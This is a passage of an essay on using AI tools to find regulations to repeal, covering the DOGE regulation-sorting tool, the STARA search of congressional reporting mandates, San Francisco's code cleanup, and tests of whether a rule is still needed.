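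The federal plans were the most ambitious. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office created by the Trump administration, had built a tool to sort about 200,000 federal regulations and wanted to eliminate half of them. The housing department had tried the tool on more than 1,000 sections of regulations, and an employee there said it had misread some of the law. Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the rules agencies repealed because of the tool.

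The tool mainly checked whether a statute required each regulation. Lawyers need to know this before an agency can repeal a rule, but it is a poor test of whether the rule is useful. A statute may require an agency to keep food safe but let it choose the temperature for storing pork. The statute would not require that specific temperature rule, but the rule would still prevent illness.

Congress has done less with a similar list of its own requirements. Surani and colleagues report that STARA found more than 11,000 reporting mandates in the U.S. Code, including thousands missing from the House clerk's official list. They call the findings a starting point for reform and report no repeals.

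### Choosing between the two routes

Repealing rules directly has a better record than enforcing them strictly in the hope that they will be changed. San Francisco removed many requirements within about 13 months of proposing to do so, while the best example of change through strict enforcement involves a few speed limits that one mayor could alter himself. But most of what San Francisco removed were duties of its own staff, such as a report on newspaper racks, rather than offenses that a resident could commit. Repealing those offenses would probably meet more determined opposition.

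A search can also find rules that an agent should not wait for legislators to repeal. San Francisco's code requires anyone working on a public works contract to be a citizen. Surani and colleagues note that this probably violates a federal law against discrimination. If so, an agent that strictly followed the city's rule when hiring would cause its principal to violate the federal law, and a lawsuit against the principal might be the first sign that the rule was bad.

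The two routes could work together. Agents' records would show reviewers which rules delay or prevent work, and a legal search would add obsolete rules that never delay anyone. Reviewers would then have to consult the people each rule is meant to protect as well as those who must obey it. They should also propose repeals in batches small enough for legislators to read. Calvillo asked for "bite-sized ordinances", and AI makes her request more important because it can find rules to cut much faster than anyone can check them.

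The city could test with little risk whether a report is needed by suspending it for a year and seeing who asks for it. The same test would be reckless for the rule against locking a fire door, because most workshops would have no fire that year and the rule would look useless until a fire broke out.
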